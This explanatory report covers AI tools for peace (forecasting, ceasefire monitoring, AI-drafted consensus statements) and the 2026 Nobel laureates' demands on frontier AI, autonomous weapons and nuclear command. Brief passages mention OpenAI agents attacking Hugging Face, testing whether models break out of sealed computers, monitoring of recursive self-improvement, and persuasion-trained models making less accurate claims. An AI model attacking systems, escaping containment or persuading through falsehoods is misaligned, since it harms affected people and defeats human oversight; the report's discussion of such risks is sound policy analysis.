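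Even an accurate forecast helps only if someone acts on it. In PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to a funder, the VIEWS team wrote that the British, German and Canadian governments use its forecasts, but that it has "no means to know exactly what role" they play in decisions. The exception is a project with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, not yet launched at the time of the report, that would release money for food crises when the forecasts reach a set level. Hegre's team thinks forecasts are more likely to help people limit the effects of a war than to prevent it. That would still help families a great deal, for example if food reached them before the roads closed.

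### Monitoring a ceasefire

Each side in a ceasefire fears that the other will use the pause to rearm and attack. Monitoring makes cheating easier to detect and therefore less tempting. AI can compare two satellite images of the same village and mark burnt roofs, fresh trenches or vehicles that were not there before. Radar satellites can take such images through cloud and at night. On the ground, software can sort sounds recorded by microphones into shelling, gunfire and thunder. Analysts then check the dozens of places the software has marked instead of searching thousands.

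Satellite images can't show a rifle shot or who fired the shell that left a crater. A program trained in one landscape may mistake farmers burning stubble for an attack in another. The accused side can also dismiss a finding as a computer error, so monitors need people who can check it and explain it to both armies. A supplier can also cut off access to images, as the United States temporarily did in March 2025 with the commercial satellite images it had been supplying to Ukraine.

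Experience with older monitoring technology suggests that a lack of information is often not the main obstacle to peace. In the late 1970s, American civilians ran ground sensors in the Sinai passes between the Egyptian and Israeli armies. The peace held, but both governments wanted it to. In eastern Ukraine, monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) used drones, cameras and acoustic sensors and recorded hundreds of thousands of ceasefire violations, but Russia still launched its full-scale invasion in 2022.

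Sudan is a more recent example. Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab used satellite images to follow the siege of El Fasher and warned repeatedly of a massacre. Fighters of the Rapid Support Forces took the city in October 2025 and killed large numbers of civilians. The images may one day help convict someone. But faster software would not have saved the city, because the warnings came early enough and no outside force acted on them.

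### Consulting a population

Peace talks usually involve a few dozen people, mostly armed men or men with armed backing. A mediator can use an online "collective dialogue" to hear from hundreds or thousands of others. Participants answer a question in their own words and vote on a sample of other people's answers. Nobody can vote on every answer, so software estimates each person's missing votes from the votes of people who answered similarly. The mediator can then see how much support each answer has in each group.

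The software can also rank answers by how well they bridge a divide. One simple method scores each answer by its support in the group that likes it least. Suppose 98 percent of one side and 50 percent of the other support a first answer, and 70 and 68 percent support a second. The first has more support on average, but the second ranks higher because its lowest figure is 68 instead of 50. A larger group gets no advantage from its size.

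*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the United Nations has run more than 60 of these dialogues since 2020, in countries including Yemen, Iraq, Lebanon and Haiti. Stephanie Williams, a UN envoy, used them during the ceasefire negotiations in Libya. The Libyan rivals signed a ceasefire in October 2020. A military stalemate and pressure from foreign backers also pushed them towards it, and nobody can say how much the dialogues contributed.

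Such a dialogue reaches only people who have a phone, a connection and enough trust to answer honestly. In a town under a militia's control, that may exclude the people the envoy most needs to hear. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI saves the mediator's time but not the participants', who still have to read, write and come back. Its solution is to let AI representatives deliberate for them. This would save effort, but villagers who never took part in the argument might feel little obligation to respect the result.

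### Drafting a text that both sides accept

The main experiment on AI-drafted agreement is by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science*. They built a "Habermas Machine", named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Small groups, usually of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each discussion went as follows:

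1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each person would rank them, and the system held a simulated election to choose the best.
3. The participants rated and ranked a few of these statements, and the winner went back to the group.
4. Each person privately wrote a criticism of the winner.
5. The system wrote revised statements, the group ranked those, and everyone chose between the original winner and the revised one.

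The team compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six. One member of each group acted as mediator, with a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time and the human's 44 percent. The machine's advantage was modest, and the human mediators were amateurs. The test also left out the criticism stage, which a skilled human might have used well.

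The researchers measured agreement on a question by subtracting the minority's share of the group from the majority's, so a 4–1 split scores 60 points and a 3–2 split scores 20. After the discussions, agreement rose by about eight points on average, as if one group in five had moved from 3–2 to 4–1. In one set of groups, unanimity rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Agreement did not rise among people who only read and rated each other's opinions.

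The AI achieved this without ignoring the minority. Minority opinions made up 29 percent of the total and had about that much weight in the first statements, rising to 36 percent in the revised ones. But opinions also converged in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the private, step-by-step procedure may matter more than the AI. A patient human mediator could use the same procedure without AI, though not with a thousand people at once.

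Tessler and colleagues repeated the experiment with a representative group of 200 people and again found more agreement. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. Support for making asylum easier rose from 39 to 51 percent, for example, but views on Brexit did not move. That is a bad sign for wars, in which identities are usually at least as entrenched. Only the original team has published repetitions so far, so an independent replication would be valuable.

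Critics have mostly attacked the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with real deliberation, and that Habermas did not make consensus the aim of deliberation. Palomo Hernández argues that choosing what to optimise already assumes a view of what deliberation is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic life. In a follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), Tessler's team replies in part that common ground need not mean shared belief. A useful statement might set out one point on which the group agrees and another on which it disagrees, giving the next meeting an agenda.

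One well-documented attempt to use these methods during a war took place from April to July 2024, when Konya and colleagues worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of Israeli and Palestinian civil society groups. Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first held separate dialogues about their values and "red lines". About 120 people then took part in a joint dialogue. Software ranked their answers by support across the three groups, and OpenAI's GPT-4 turned the highest-ranked answers into short statements in Hebrew, Arabic and English. Native speakers and representatives of each side checked the wording, and the participants took a final vote without AI.

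At least 90 percent of each group accepted five demands to world leaders, and all three groups ranked "an immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" first. That is impressive given the mood at the time, but every participant was already a peacebuilder. Konya's team warns against reading the results as Israeli or Palestinian public opinion, and calls the work a case study, not research. One of the most useful steps came from people talking. Israeli participants had called any justification of the 7 October attack a red line, and in discussion the organisers agreed that explaining the attack was different from justifying it.

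A shared text solves only part of the problem in a war. British volunteers lose nothing by endorsing a statement about the voting age, but an army that withdraws from a hill may not get it back. Each side must believe the other will comply, which depends on guarantees, monitors and money. Software that maximises endorsement may also favour vague wording. In 1967 the UN Security Council called on Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict", and governments have argued ever since about whether that meant all the territories. The vagueness got the resolution passed, but a mediator should know when a draft postpones a dispute instead of settling it.

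### Persuasion that makes conflict worse

Software that predicts what each side will endorse could also help a propagandist. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion so far. In three experiments, 76,977 people each talked with one of 19 language models that tried to change their minds on one of 707 political issues. The researchers then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

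Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 percent. These are relative increases, so a model that had moved opinion by 10 points would move it by about 15 with the training. Using larger models or tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information quickly, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

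If training matters more than size, a militia or a small government may not need a frontier model to run a persuasive campaign. It could use a smaller model to convince villagers that the other side has broken a ceasefire, by sending them many specific details, some of them false. The villagers would have no easy way to check, and a few revenge attacks could start real fighting.

The experiments measured what volunteers said after agreeing to a conversation with a chatbot, but people in a war zone may ignore a chatbot or never encounter one. Persuasive AI can also serve peace, for instance by talking someone out of believing a false rumour. But mediators, unlike propagandists, need a reputation for honesty. If people discovered that a mediator's AI had secretly been trained to persuade, the whole negotiation could lose credibility.

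### What would count as proof?

Prevention is hard to prove because a war that doesn't happen looks the same whether someone prevented it or it was never coming. If a warning helps prevent a war, the forecast can look wrong. Researchers can get around this by choosing at random which of many similar places get help, then comparing them with the rest. In *How to Promote Order and Property Rights under Weak Rule of Law?* (2014), Blattman, Hartman and Blair did this in Liberia, without AI. Of 246 towns, 86 chosen at random received training in settling disputes. A year later, those towns had less violence than the others but more extrajudicial punishment.

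A trial of forecasting could work in the same way. An agency would list the districts that its model rates most dangerous, send prevention teams to half of them at random, and count deaths in both halves. Choosing at random is easier to defend ethically if the agency can't afford to reach every district. Suppose 10 percent of the listed districts would normally turn violent within a year and the teams cut that to 5 percent. The trial would need about 430 districts in each half for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. If the teams cut the figure only to 7 percent, the trial would need about 1,350 in each half. To test the forecast as well as the teams, the agency would also have to send some teams to districts that local experts chose without the model.

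To test AI drafting, researchers could begin with disputes over grazing land or water, which are common enough to compare. They would give AI drafts to some mediators, chosen at random, while the rest worked as usual. They should then measure whether each agreement still holds a year later, since 56 percent of people liking a text is little evidence that an agreement will last.

Wars between states are too rare for randomized trials, and no government would let a lottery decide whether it gets a mediator. Researchers would have to compare past cases, as Virginia Page Fortna did in *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008). She accounted for peacekeepers' tendency to go to harder conflicts and found that peace lasts longer where they are present. A similar study of AI tools would need many negotiations with and without them, and mediators would have to disclose when they used one. Until there are enough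 cases, the best evidence would be negotiators' own records showing that a forecast, an image or a draft had changed what one side would accept.

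## What did the laureates ask governments to do, and how far have governments come?

The laureates made two appeals to governments in 2026. In July, a large assembly in Rome asked for a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI and a treaty on AI in nuclear command and control. In December, the peace laureates asked for an immediate freeze on the most advanced AI and a ban on autonomous weapons. Governments have come furthest on nuclear weapons, where several have promised to leave the launch decision to people. None of those promises is a treaty, and no major power has agreed to a freeze.

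### The Rome Declaration

International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), a doctors' federation that won the 1985 Nobel Peace Prize, started the July assembly with the Nobel Laureates Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War, according to IPPNW's *Global Nobel Laureates Call for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). Mares, in *Nobel laureates call pope's encyclical a 'clarion call'*, lists Harvard Medical School and the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory among the co-sponsors. A member of the Russian Academy of Sciences and researchers from the leading AI companies attended.

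The organisers wrote at least part of the declaration in advance. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) quotes a line from their preparatory papers about "an equally dangerous AI race", and the same line is in the finished text.

Reports give the declaration at least four different titles. The correct one is "Humanity at the Threshold: A Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons", subtitled "Toward an Unarmed and Disarming Peace", as it appears in the adopted text in Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). Its short name is "Rome Declaration". Several reporters turned the subtitle into a title, such as Inter Press Service's "The Rome Declaration for a Disarmed and Disarming Peace". The longest version, in ICN's *Nobel Laureates sign Rome Declaration on Nuclear Weapons and AI*, comes from the Vatican's media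 service. It is misleading because it adds autonomous weapons and "new digital protocols", which the adopted text does not mention.

Two slightly different versions of the text are also in circulation. The copy on the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* website misspells the title of Leo's encyclical, and in it the signatories ask nuclear states to "strengthen strategic stability". *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), published by the Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, spells the title correctly and omits the phrase about stability. Clarke quotes the sentence in the Elders' wording, so that is probably the later version. The cut may have been deliberate. "Strategic stability" usually means a balance in which no nuclear power would gain by striking first, which assumes deterrence, and in the preamble the signatories reject security built on the threat of mutual destruction.

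The number of signatories is less clear. *Experts, scholars sign Rome declaration for AI, nuclear disarmament* (Adibuah, 2026) reported more than 200. Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026) reported that more than 200 participants "affirmed" the document, 30 of them laureates or laureate organisations. Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin published a photograph of the signed page with a caption giving the number of Nobel laureates as "over a dozen". All three reports can be right if the whole assembly adopted the text and some of the laureates then signed it in public. Those who signed in public included Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, and the Congolese surgeon Denis Mukwege. The organisers now invite the public to sign through a page called *Sign the Rome Declaration on AI & Nuclear Weapons*, so later totals will be a poor measure of what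 laureates think.

The declaration has six principles, with demands for companies as well as states. It says AI developers should publish the principles that guide their models' behaviour and be liable if the models break them. It also says nobody should begin fully automated "recursive self-improvement" without the means to monitor and halt it. In this process, AI systems do the research to build better AI systems, which then do the next round faster. The declaration also calls on governments and companies to set up shared checks that would make a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI possible.

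The participants asked that no automated system ever make the final decision to launch nuclear weapons. Mares describes the treaty they want as a ban on AI in nuclear launch systems, but the text would prohibit only the "reckless" integration of AI, and every government will consider its own integration careful.

Some of the laureates' less noticed demands are more specific. The laureates want nuclear states to lower alert levels, give leaders more time to decide, and stop planning to launch on warning. They also want each government to hold fail-safe reviews, in which it searches its own forces for ways that an intruder or a faulty program could cause an unauthorised launch. These steps would reduce the danger of a false alarm whether or not AI caused it, and a government could take most of them without waiting for a treaty.

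Participants and outside experts had modest expectations for the declaration. A speaker at the assembly from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, thought the best result was the discussion the declaration would prompt, more than the text itself. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, quoted by Clarke, called the declaration "a useful starting point" and said that governments must now turn its principles into rules.

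### The final declaration

Ira Helfand, an American doctor representing IPPNW, read the final declaration aloud at the end of the December summit. IPPNW's part in both events may explain why the two texts overlap so much. Masi (2026) quotes the December text at length in Italian in *L'AI non regolamentata è una minaccia per l'umanità*.

The peace laureates say unregulated AI poses a threat different in kind from that of any earlier technology. They ask for an immediate freeze on developing, testing and using recursive self-improvement and other frontier technologies, unless someone can show an independent third party that they are safe. They also want an end to military use of AI and to AI surveillance of civilian populations, and a binding ban on autonomous weapons that remove meaningful human judgment from decisions to use lethal force. Their statement that no machine may decide by itself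 to take a human life closely follows what Pope Francis told the G7 in 2024.

ANSA, Italy's main news agency, summarised these requests in one line, which Zazoom's *L’AI non regolamentata è una minaccia per l’umanità* (2026) reproduces. It lists an immediate freeze on unregulated AI, a ban on autonomous weapons, and a UN treaty modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. The summary describes the ban correctly, but its wording makes the freeze sound broader than it is. For example, spam filters are unregulated in most countries, and nobody in Rome proposed freezing them.

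The comparison with CERN does not fit the treaty that Masi quotes. The laureates ask for negotiations under the United Nations on a binding treaty, with an international agency that can verify and enforce the rules, and CERN has never had an enforcement role. The Vatican news service's summary, relayed in Zazoom's *Summit Nobel per la Pace appello finale* (2026), mentions a binding treaty but not CERN. The laureates may also have suggested a joint laboratory, in which case ANSA combined two separate ideas.

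Several companion texts came out on the same day. Young participants presented a Youth Declaration, Monsignor Antonio Staglianò read a statement from an interreligious dialogue, and Italian pupils performed their own School Declaration for Peace. Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia also introduced the Rome Call, which is separate from the Rome Declaration. It is a list of voluntary ethical principles for AI that Microsoft, IBM and others signed with a Vatican academy in 2020.

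| Subject | Rome Declaration, July | Final declaration, December |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | Coordinated slowdown with shared checks | Immediate freeze unless developers prove safety to a third party |
| Recursive self-improvement | Only if people can monitor and halt it | Ban on the fully automated form |
| Autonomous weapons | No demand | Binding ban, and an end to all military use of AI |
| AI in nuclear command and control | Treaty against "reckless" integration | Binding ban on any further integration |
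| Nuclear weapons | Elimination within an agreed period, lower alert levels meanwhile | Urgent elimination; every state to join the treaty banning them |
| International body | More research and dialogue | Agency that verifies and enforces |

The laureates' demands have grown quickly. Clarke notes that a similar assembly in Chicago in 2025 included a call for more dialogue between states about AI. The July assembly asked for a slowdown, and less than five months later the peace laureates asked for a freeze. The July text came from different authors, who wanted wording that an assembly including AI company staff and nuclear planners could adopt, while the peace laureates in December spoke only for themselves.

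The stronger text is also less consistent. Its call to end the military use of AI, taken literally, would stop armies from using AI to shoot down rockets or schedule ambulances, and would make a separate ban on autonomous weapons unnecessary. It also conflicts with the nuclear demand, in which the laureates accept that governments may be unable to undo existing integration. The laureates may have meant the broad demand as an ideal and the narrower ones as what they expect governments to negotiate.

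### The treaty and the red lines

The peace laureates want the treaty to build on the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and peace laureate, presented at the United Nations in September 2025. More than 200 people had signed it, according to The Hans India's *World Leaders and AI Pioneers Urge UN*. One was Giorgio Parisi, the physicist who spoke to President Mattarella during the December summit. The signatories listed subjects for negotiation, such as autonomous weapons and AI that copies itself. Newser's *Nobel Laureates Demand 'Red Lines' on AI* notes that they proposed no exact rules. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026, which was 27 days away when Helfand read the final declaration.

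So the laureates had to supply the details themselves, and they ask for independent safety tests, strict upper limits on what AI systems can do, and real isolation from the internet until a system has passed its final safety check. Isolation would address a problem that has already occurred, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The upper limits would be harder to write into law because there is no agreed scale for measuring capability. Regulators have mostly used the amount of training computation as a substitute. European law, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

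In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a yearly dialogue among governments. The panel can summarise evidence, but neither can impose binding rules on states. The July assembly supported the panel, which could help a future agency by settling disputes about facts. The Council of Europe opened a binding AI treaty for signature in 2024, but the treaty does not cover national defence.

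### Autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. In 2019 their expert group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. In 2023 the member states told the group to draft the elements of a possible agreement and report to the treaty's review conference in 2026.

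The group's working draft divides the weapons into two classes. States would ban those that nobody could use lawfully, for instance because their effects are impossible to predict or control. They would regulate the rest by limiting what types of target a weapon may attack, where, and for how long. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of this draft.

The Geneva talks work by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. Russia maintains that existing law is enough, and the United States and India have also resisted a binding treaty. Delegates were due at the review conference on 16–20 November 2026, two weeks before the laureates met. Even an agreement there on a new protocol could not have met the laureates' demand by December, because a protocol takes effect only six months after twenty states have accepted it.

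The UN General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority vote, but resolutions of this kind do not bind states. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for further talks on autonomous weapons, Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and 15 countries abstained. In November 2025, 156 countries supported a similar text in the Assembly's disarmament committee, but this time the United States voted against it.

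With those majorities, willing states could write their own treaty outside the Geneva talks, as they did for landmines, and leave it open for others to join. The armies most likely to field autonomous weapons would be missing at the start, but the treaty could still make the weapons harder to export and more embarrassing to use.

Any treaty also needs to define the weapons it bans, and a government can support a ban while defining them so narrowly that the ban has little effect. China has said since 2018 that it favours banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. But its definition covers only weapons that nobody can stop once they have started and that keep learning in ways their makers did not expect, and few commanders would want such a weapon. The laureates' test of "meaningful" human judgment would cover far more weapons, but negotiators would have to decide how much a person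 must know about a target and how long they must have to think.

### Human control of nuclear decisions

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment, so each can cite it to the other. It matches the July assembly's request that no automated system make the final decision, but it is a political statement, not a treaty.

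In 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise is broader than the Lima statement, which covers only the decision itself. The difference matters because a false alarm would mislead a leader before any decision is made. Russia has joined neither statement. In late 2025, most of the General Assembly backed a resolution on AI in nuclear command and control, but Russia and the United States voted against it.

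Donald Trump and Xi discussed military AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, which would cover far more than nuclear weapons. But no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). China's own account, which Catherine Thorbecke quotes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), says more generally that AI should stay "always under human control".

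An unwritten agreement can be useful if it lets officials on both sides begin drafting. Until they do, nobody can tell what it forbids, because "involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike or only that an officer switched on the machines earlier that day.

The ban demanded in December on any further integration of AI into nuclear command and control would change much more than these statements do. The United States, for example, would have to give up its plan to use AI to speed up decisions in Strategic Command. The ban is clear, unlike the phrase "reckless integration", but it would also rule out using AI as an independent check on alarms, which is probably its safest role in early warning. An exception for such checks would be sensible, though every government would then try to fit its own system into it.

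Governments are moving away from the wider goal of eliminating nuclear weapons. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. David Gross, who won the 2004 physics prize, complained at the July signing that arms control treaties have disappeared and said the danger is much greater than it was 30 years ago. He told Mares that pressure would have to come from the public, not from government leaders.

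### A freeze, a slowdown or a wait

Support for slowing AI has grown inside the industry, but few insiders want what the peace laureates want. Clarke reports that more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of late July 2026. They warned that they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then develop faster than anyone can understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" such work. Clarke calls the request vague. It is at least limited, because the signatories did not say when anyone should use the tools.

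Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Leading AI companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators into their laboratories. The government could block a risky training run. A company with a much stronger new model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

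Amodei and the laureates differ mainly on what should happen when nobody knows whether a system is safe. The final declaration would stop the work until the developer proves safety, while Amodei's plan would let it continue after 90 days unless the government finds a reason to intervene. No existing test can show that a general-purpose system is safe in everything people might do with it, so the laureates' freeze could last for many years, even though they describe it as conditional. Amodei's 90-day wait, on the other hand, may be too short for anyone to find a fault.

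A workable rule would probably need something between the two, such as a list of specific dangers that a developer must rule out. Testers need such a list to check whether a model is "safe". For example, they can check whether it breaks out of a sealed computer or will help a novice make a virus.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of its own regulation and uses it to keep out competitors, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers that a new company cannot. But a compulsory wait after building a much stronger model would mostly restrict the few companies that can build one, including Anthropic. Requiring every small developer to get a licence would be much stronger evidence for Sacks's charge. The plan could still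 be right even if Anthropic benefits from it, so it should be judged on its contents.

Trump said in early November 2026 that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026). Even Amodei's plan therefore faces serious opposition in the United States, where most of the leading companies are based, and the laureates' freeze has almost no chance of being adopted there in the near term.

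### A joint laboratory or an inspectorate

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 to build particle accelerators that none of them could easily afford alone. Its members share the costs, and scientists from many countries work there. Its founding treaty bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results. A "CERN for AI" would likewise pool money, computers and researchers. It could put safety ahead of profit and share the benefits with countries that have no large AI companies.

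The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, instead checks states' declarations of their nuclear material. Its inspectors measure the material, seal containers, install cameras and take samples. They cannot punish a state themselves, but if the figures don't match, the agency reports the state to its governing board, which can refer the case to the UN Security Council.

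A joint laboratory cannot stop others from building something dangerous. CERN did not need that power because companies were not competing with it in particle physics. A joint AI laboratory would have competitors from its first day and might become one more participant in the race. An inspectorate can set limits for everyone, but it invents nothing, so its members have less to gain from joining. The agency in the final declaration is an inspectorate with the extra task of developing further safeguards.

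Governments could combine the two by giving a joint laboratory the sole right to build the most powerful systems and sending inspectors to make sure nobody else does. The United States proposed something similar for atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union refused. A monopoly would also give whoever ran the laboratory enormous power, which is the kind of concentration the July assembly complained about.

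Supporters of the IAEA comparison seldom mention that the agency mainly inspects countries that have given up nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspections only at sites they choose to offer. The countries that most need AI inspections are the leaders, the United States and China. New START may be a better model for them, since it let American and Russian inspectors visit each other's bases at short notice up to 18 times a year.

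### Could inspectors detect cheating?

The largest AI training runs would be harder to hide than critics of limits on AI suggest. These critics say a government could secretly break any limit because software is invisible and easy to copy, but the largest runs also need many chips and a lot of electricity. Suppose a run needs 10²⁷ operations and one advanced chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The run takes 2.5 × 10¹² chip-seconds, or about 29 million chip-days. To finish in 90 days, a developer needs about 320,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would use about 450 megawatts, as much as more than 300,000 American homes.

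A site that size is hard to hide because satellites can see its buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Anyone hiding only 10,000 chips would need about eight years for the same run. The supply of chips is also easier to monitor than that of most dangerous goods, because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the chips. Governments could register each chip's owner and location and let inspectors count the chips.

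Counting chips does not show what they are used for. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, suggested that chips could record occasional snapshots of a model as it trains. Inspectors would then rerun randomly chosen stretches between snapshots to check the developer's account of the training. If a developer had falsified 5 percent of the stretches and inspectors reran 60, they would have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one, since the chance of missing them all is 0.95^60, or about 0.05. The method would need secure hardware and a way to protect trade secrets, and it can't find undeclared computers.

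More efficient methods would gradually weaken the system. If researchers cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third every year, a run that takes 320,000 chips today would take about 12,000 in three years, and inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller sites. Smugglers have also moved advanced chips past American export controls, so any register would be incomplete from the start. Recursive self-improvement is even harder to monitor, since it may consist of thousands of modest experiments that look like ordinary customer work from outside.

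Monitoring chips and data centres would be of little help in verifying a ban on autonomous weapons. A drone that needs an operator's approval for each attack can look identical to one that does not, because the only difference is a few lines of code that an army could change the night before a battle. Inspectors would have to rely on records of past attacks, captured weapons and people willing to talk. A ban could still work as a rule that soldiers learn and courts apply, just as armies accept a duty not to shoot prisoners even though no inspectorate checks that they comply.

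Outsiders are least able to verify the pledge on nuclear command and control, because no government will let foreigners examine the system that protects its ability to retaliate. It is also the pledge on which governments have made the most progress, perhaps because a promise that nobody can check is easy to make. The promise may still be sincere, since leaders have selfish reasons not to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

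### Rivals and delayed benefits

A country that stops alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China and adopts a 90-day wait before each new generation of models, while China has no such rule. Two waits would use up the lead. A country can therefore make one short delay alone without losing much, but it needs the other side's agreement to delay repeatedly.

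The July assembly took account of this by asking for a coordinated slowdown with verification. The peace laureates asked for an immediate freeze and a treaty, without making the freeze depend on others joining. Governments could solve the problem by agreeing that limits begin only when all the leading countries have accepted them. That would protect each country from being bound alone, but it would also let any one of them block the treaty. The treaty banning nuclear tests was adopted in 1996 and still has not taken effect for this reason.

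Whether such an agreement is possible depends on what the rivals want. If each would rather both slow down than both race, the problem is trust, and inspections can help build it. If either believes that winning the race would give it lasting dominance, it will want to race whatever the other does, and only strong penalties or a serious scare would change its mind. Leaders may not know which of these describes their opponent, or even themselves.

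A freeze could also kill people. If frontier AI would bring forward a good cancer drug by a year, some patients who would have taken it could die during a year-long freeze. The usual reply is that medicine works the same way. Regulators withhold a new drug until trials are complete, even though some patients die waiting, because releasing drugs without full trials has killed people too. This comparison supports testing more than a freeze, because a drug trial has a defined question and an end date, and the drug's makers know what result they need.

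A freeze limited to new frontier systems would leave existing ones in use. A hospital could keep reading scans with last year's model, and much medical research needs specialised programs well below the frontier. But the laureates also ask that people prove *any* AI technology safe before using it. Applied strictly, that requirement would also cover the hospital's model and the translation and monitoring tools that mediators use.

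## Have appeals by popes and laureates changed policy or opinion before?

Appeals by popes and laureates have a mixed record. Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment probably changed some American churchgoers' minds. Two campaigns that won the Nobel Peace Prize helped bring about treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons, but most of the countries with the largest stocks of those weapons did not join.

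### American opinion after *Laudato si'*

Francis published *Laudato si'*, the first encyclical devoted to the environment, on 18 June 2015. He wrote that scientists broadly agree the climate is warming, and that protecting nature is a religious duty. Several American research groups surveyed people before and after it came out, so its effects are unusually well studied.

The best-known survey came from Yale and George Mason universities. Researchers questioned the same people in the spring and again in early October, according to George Mason University's *The Francis Effect* (2015). Commonweal, a Catholic magazine, put the number of respondents at 905. Quartz's *The Pope Francis effect* reported that the share who said global warming was happening rose from 62 to 66 percent among all Americans and from 64 to 74 percent among Catholics. Only about a fifth of American adults are Catholic,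 so the survey probably included about 180 Catholics, and a ten-point rise would be a net change of about 18 people.

Religion News Service's *Pope moves needle on global warming a little* (2015) reports that the share of Catholics who were certain of global warming rose from 31 to 44 percent. Thirty-five percent of Catholics said the pope had influenced their views, though most of them said "a little".

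In another survey series, the National Surveys on Energy and Environment, 15 percent of Americans said the encyclical had made them more convinced that warming was real and needed a response, and 3 percent said it had made them less convinced, according to the National Catholic Reporter. Catholics gave the same answers as everyone else.

*Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics* (Li, Hilgard, Scheufele and colleagues, 2016) found signs of polarisation instead. Interviewers telephoned 1,381 people the week before the encyclical was published and 1,374 two weeks after, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope’s encyclical did not rally broad support for climate change*. In the second round, 29 percent had heard of the encyclical. Liberals who had heard of it worried more about climate change than other liberals, while conservatives who had heard of it worried less than other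 conservatives. Catholics split the same way, and conservative Catholics who knew of the encyclical also thought Francis less credible on climate. A later analysis, which the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2017) summarised, concluded that whether people accepted the message depended on how credible they found him.

### Did the encyclical cause these changes?

A before-and-after survey can show that opinion changed, but other events in between could be the reason. Brookings' *The Francis effect on the greenhouse effect* names severe droughts in parts of the United States in 2015 as a likely contributor to the rise in belief. Francis also toured the country in September and spoke at the United Nations, so we can't separate the encyclical's effect on the October answers from the visit's. The spring interview may also have made respondents pay more attention to the subject.

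Comparing Catholics with everyone else removes part of the problem. If Catholics are a fifth of the population and rose ten points while the whole population rose four, everyone else must have risen about 2.5 points. Droughts and general news reached both groups, so subtracting 2.5 from ten leaves a rise of 7.5 points that might be due to the pope. This works only if nothing else affected Catholics more than other people.

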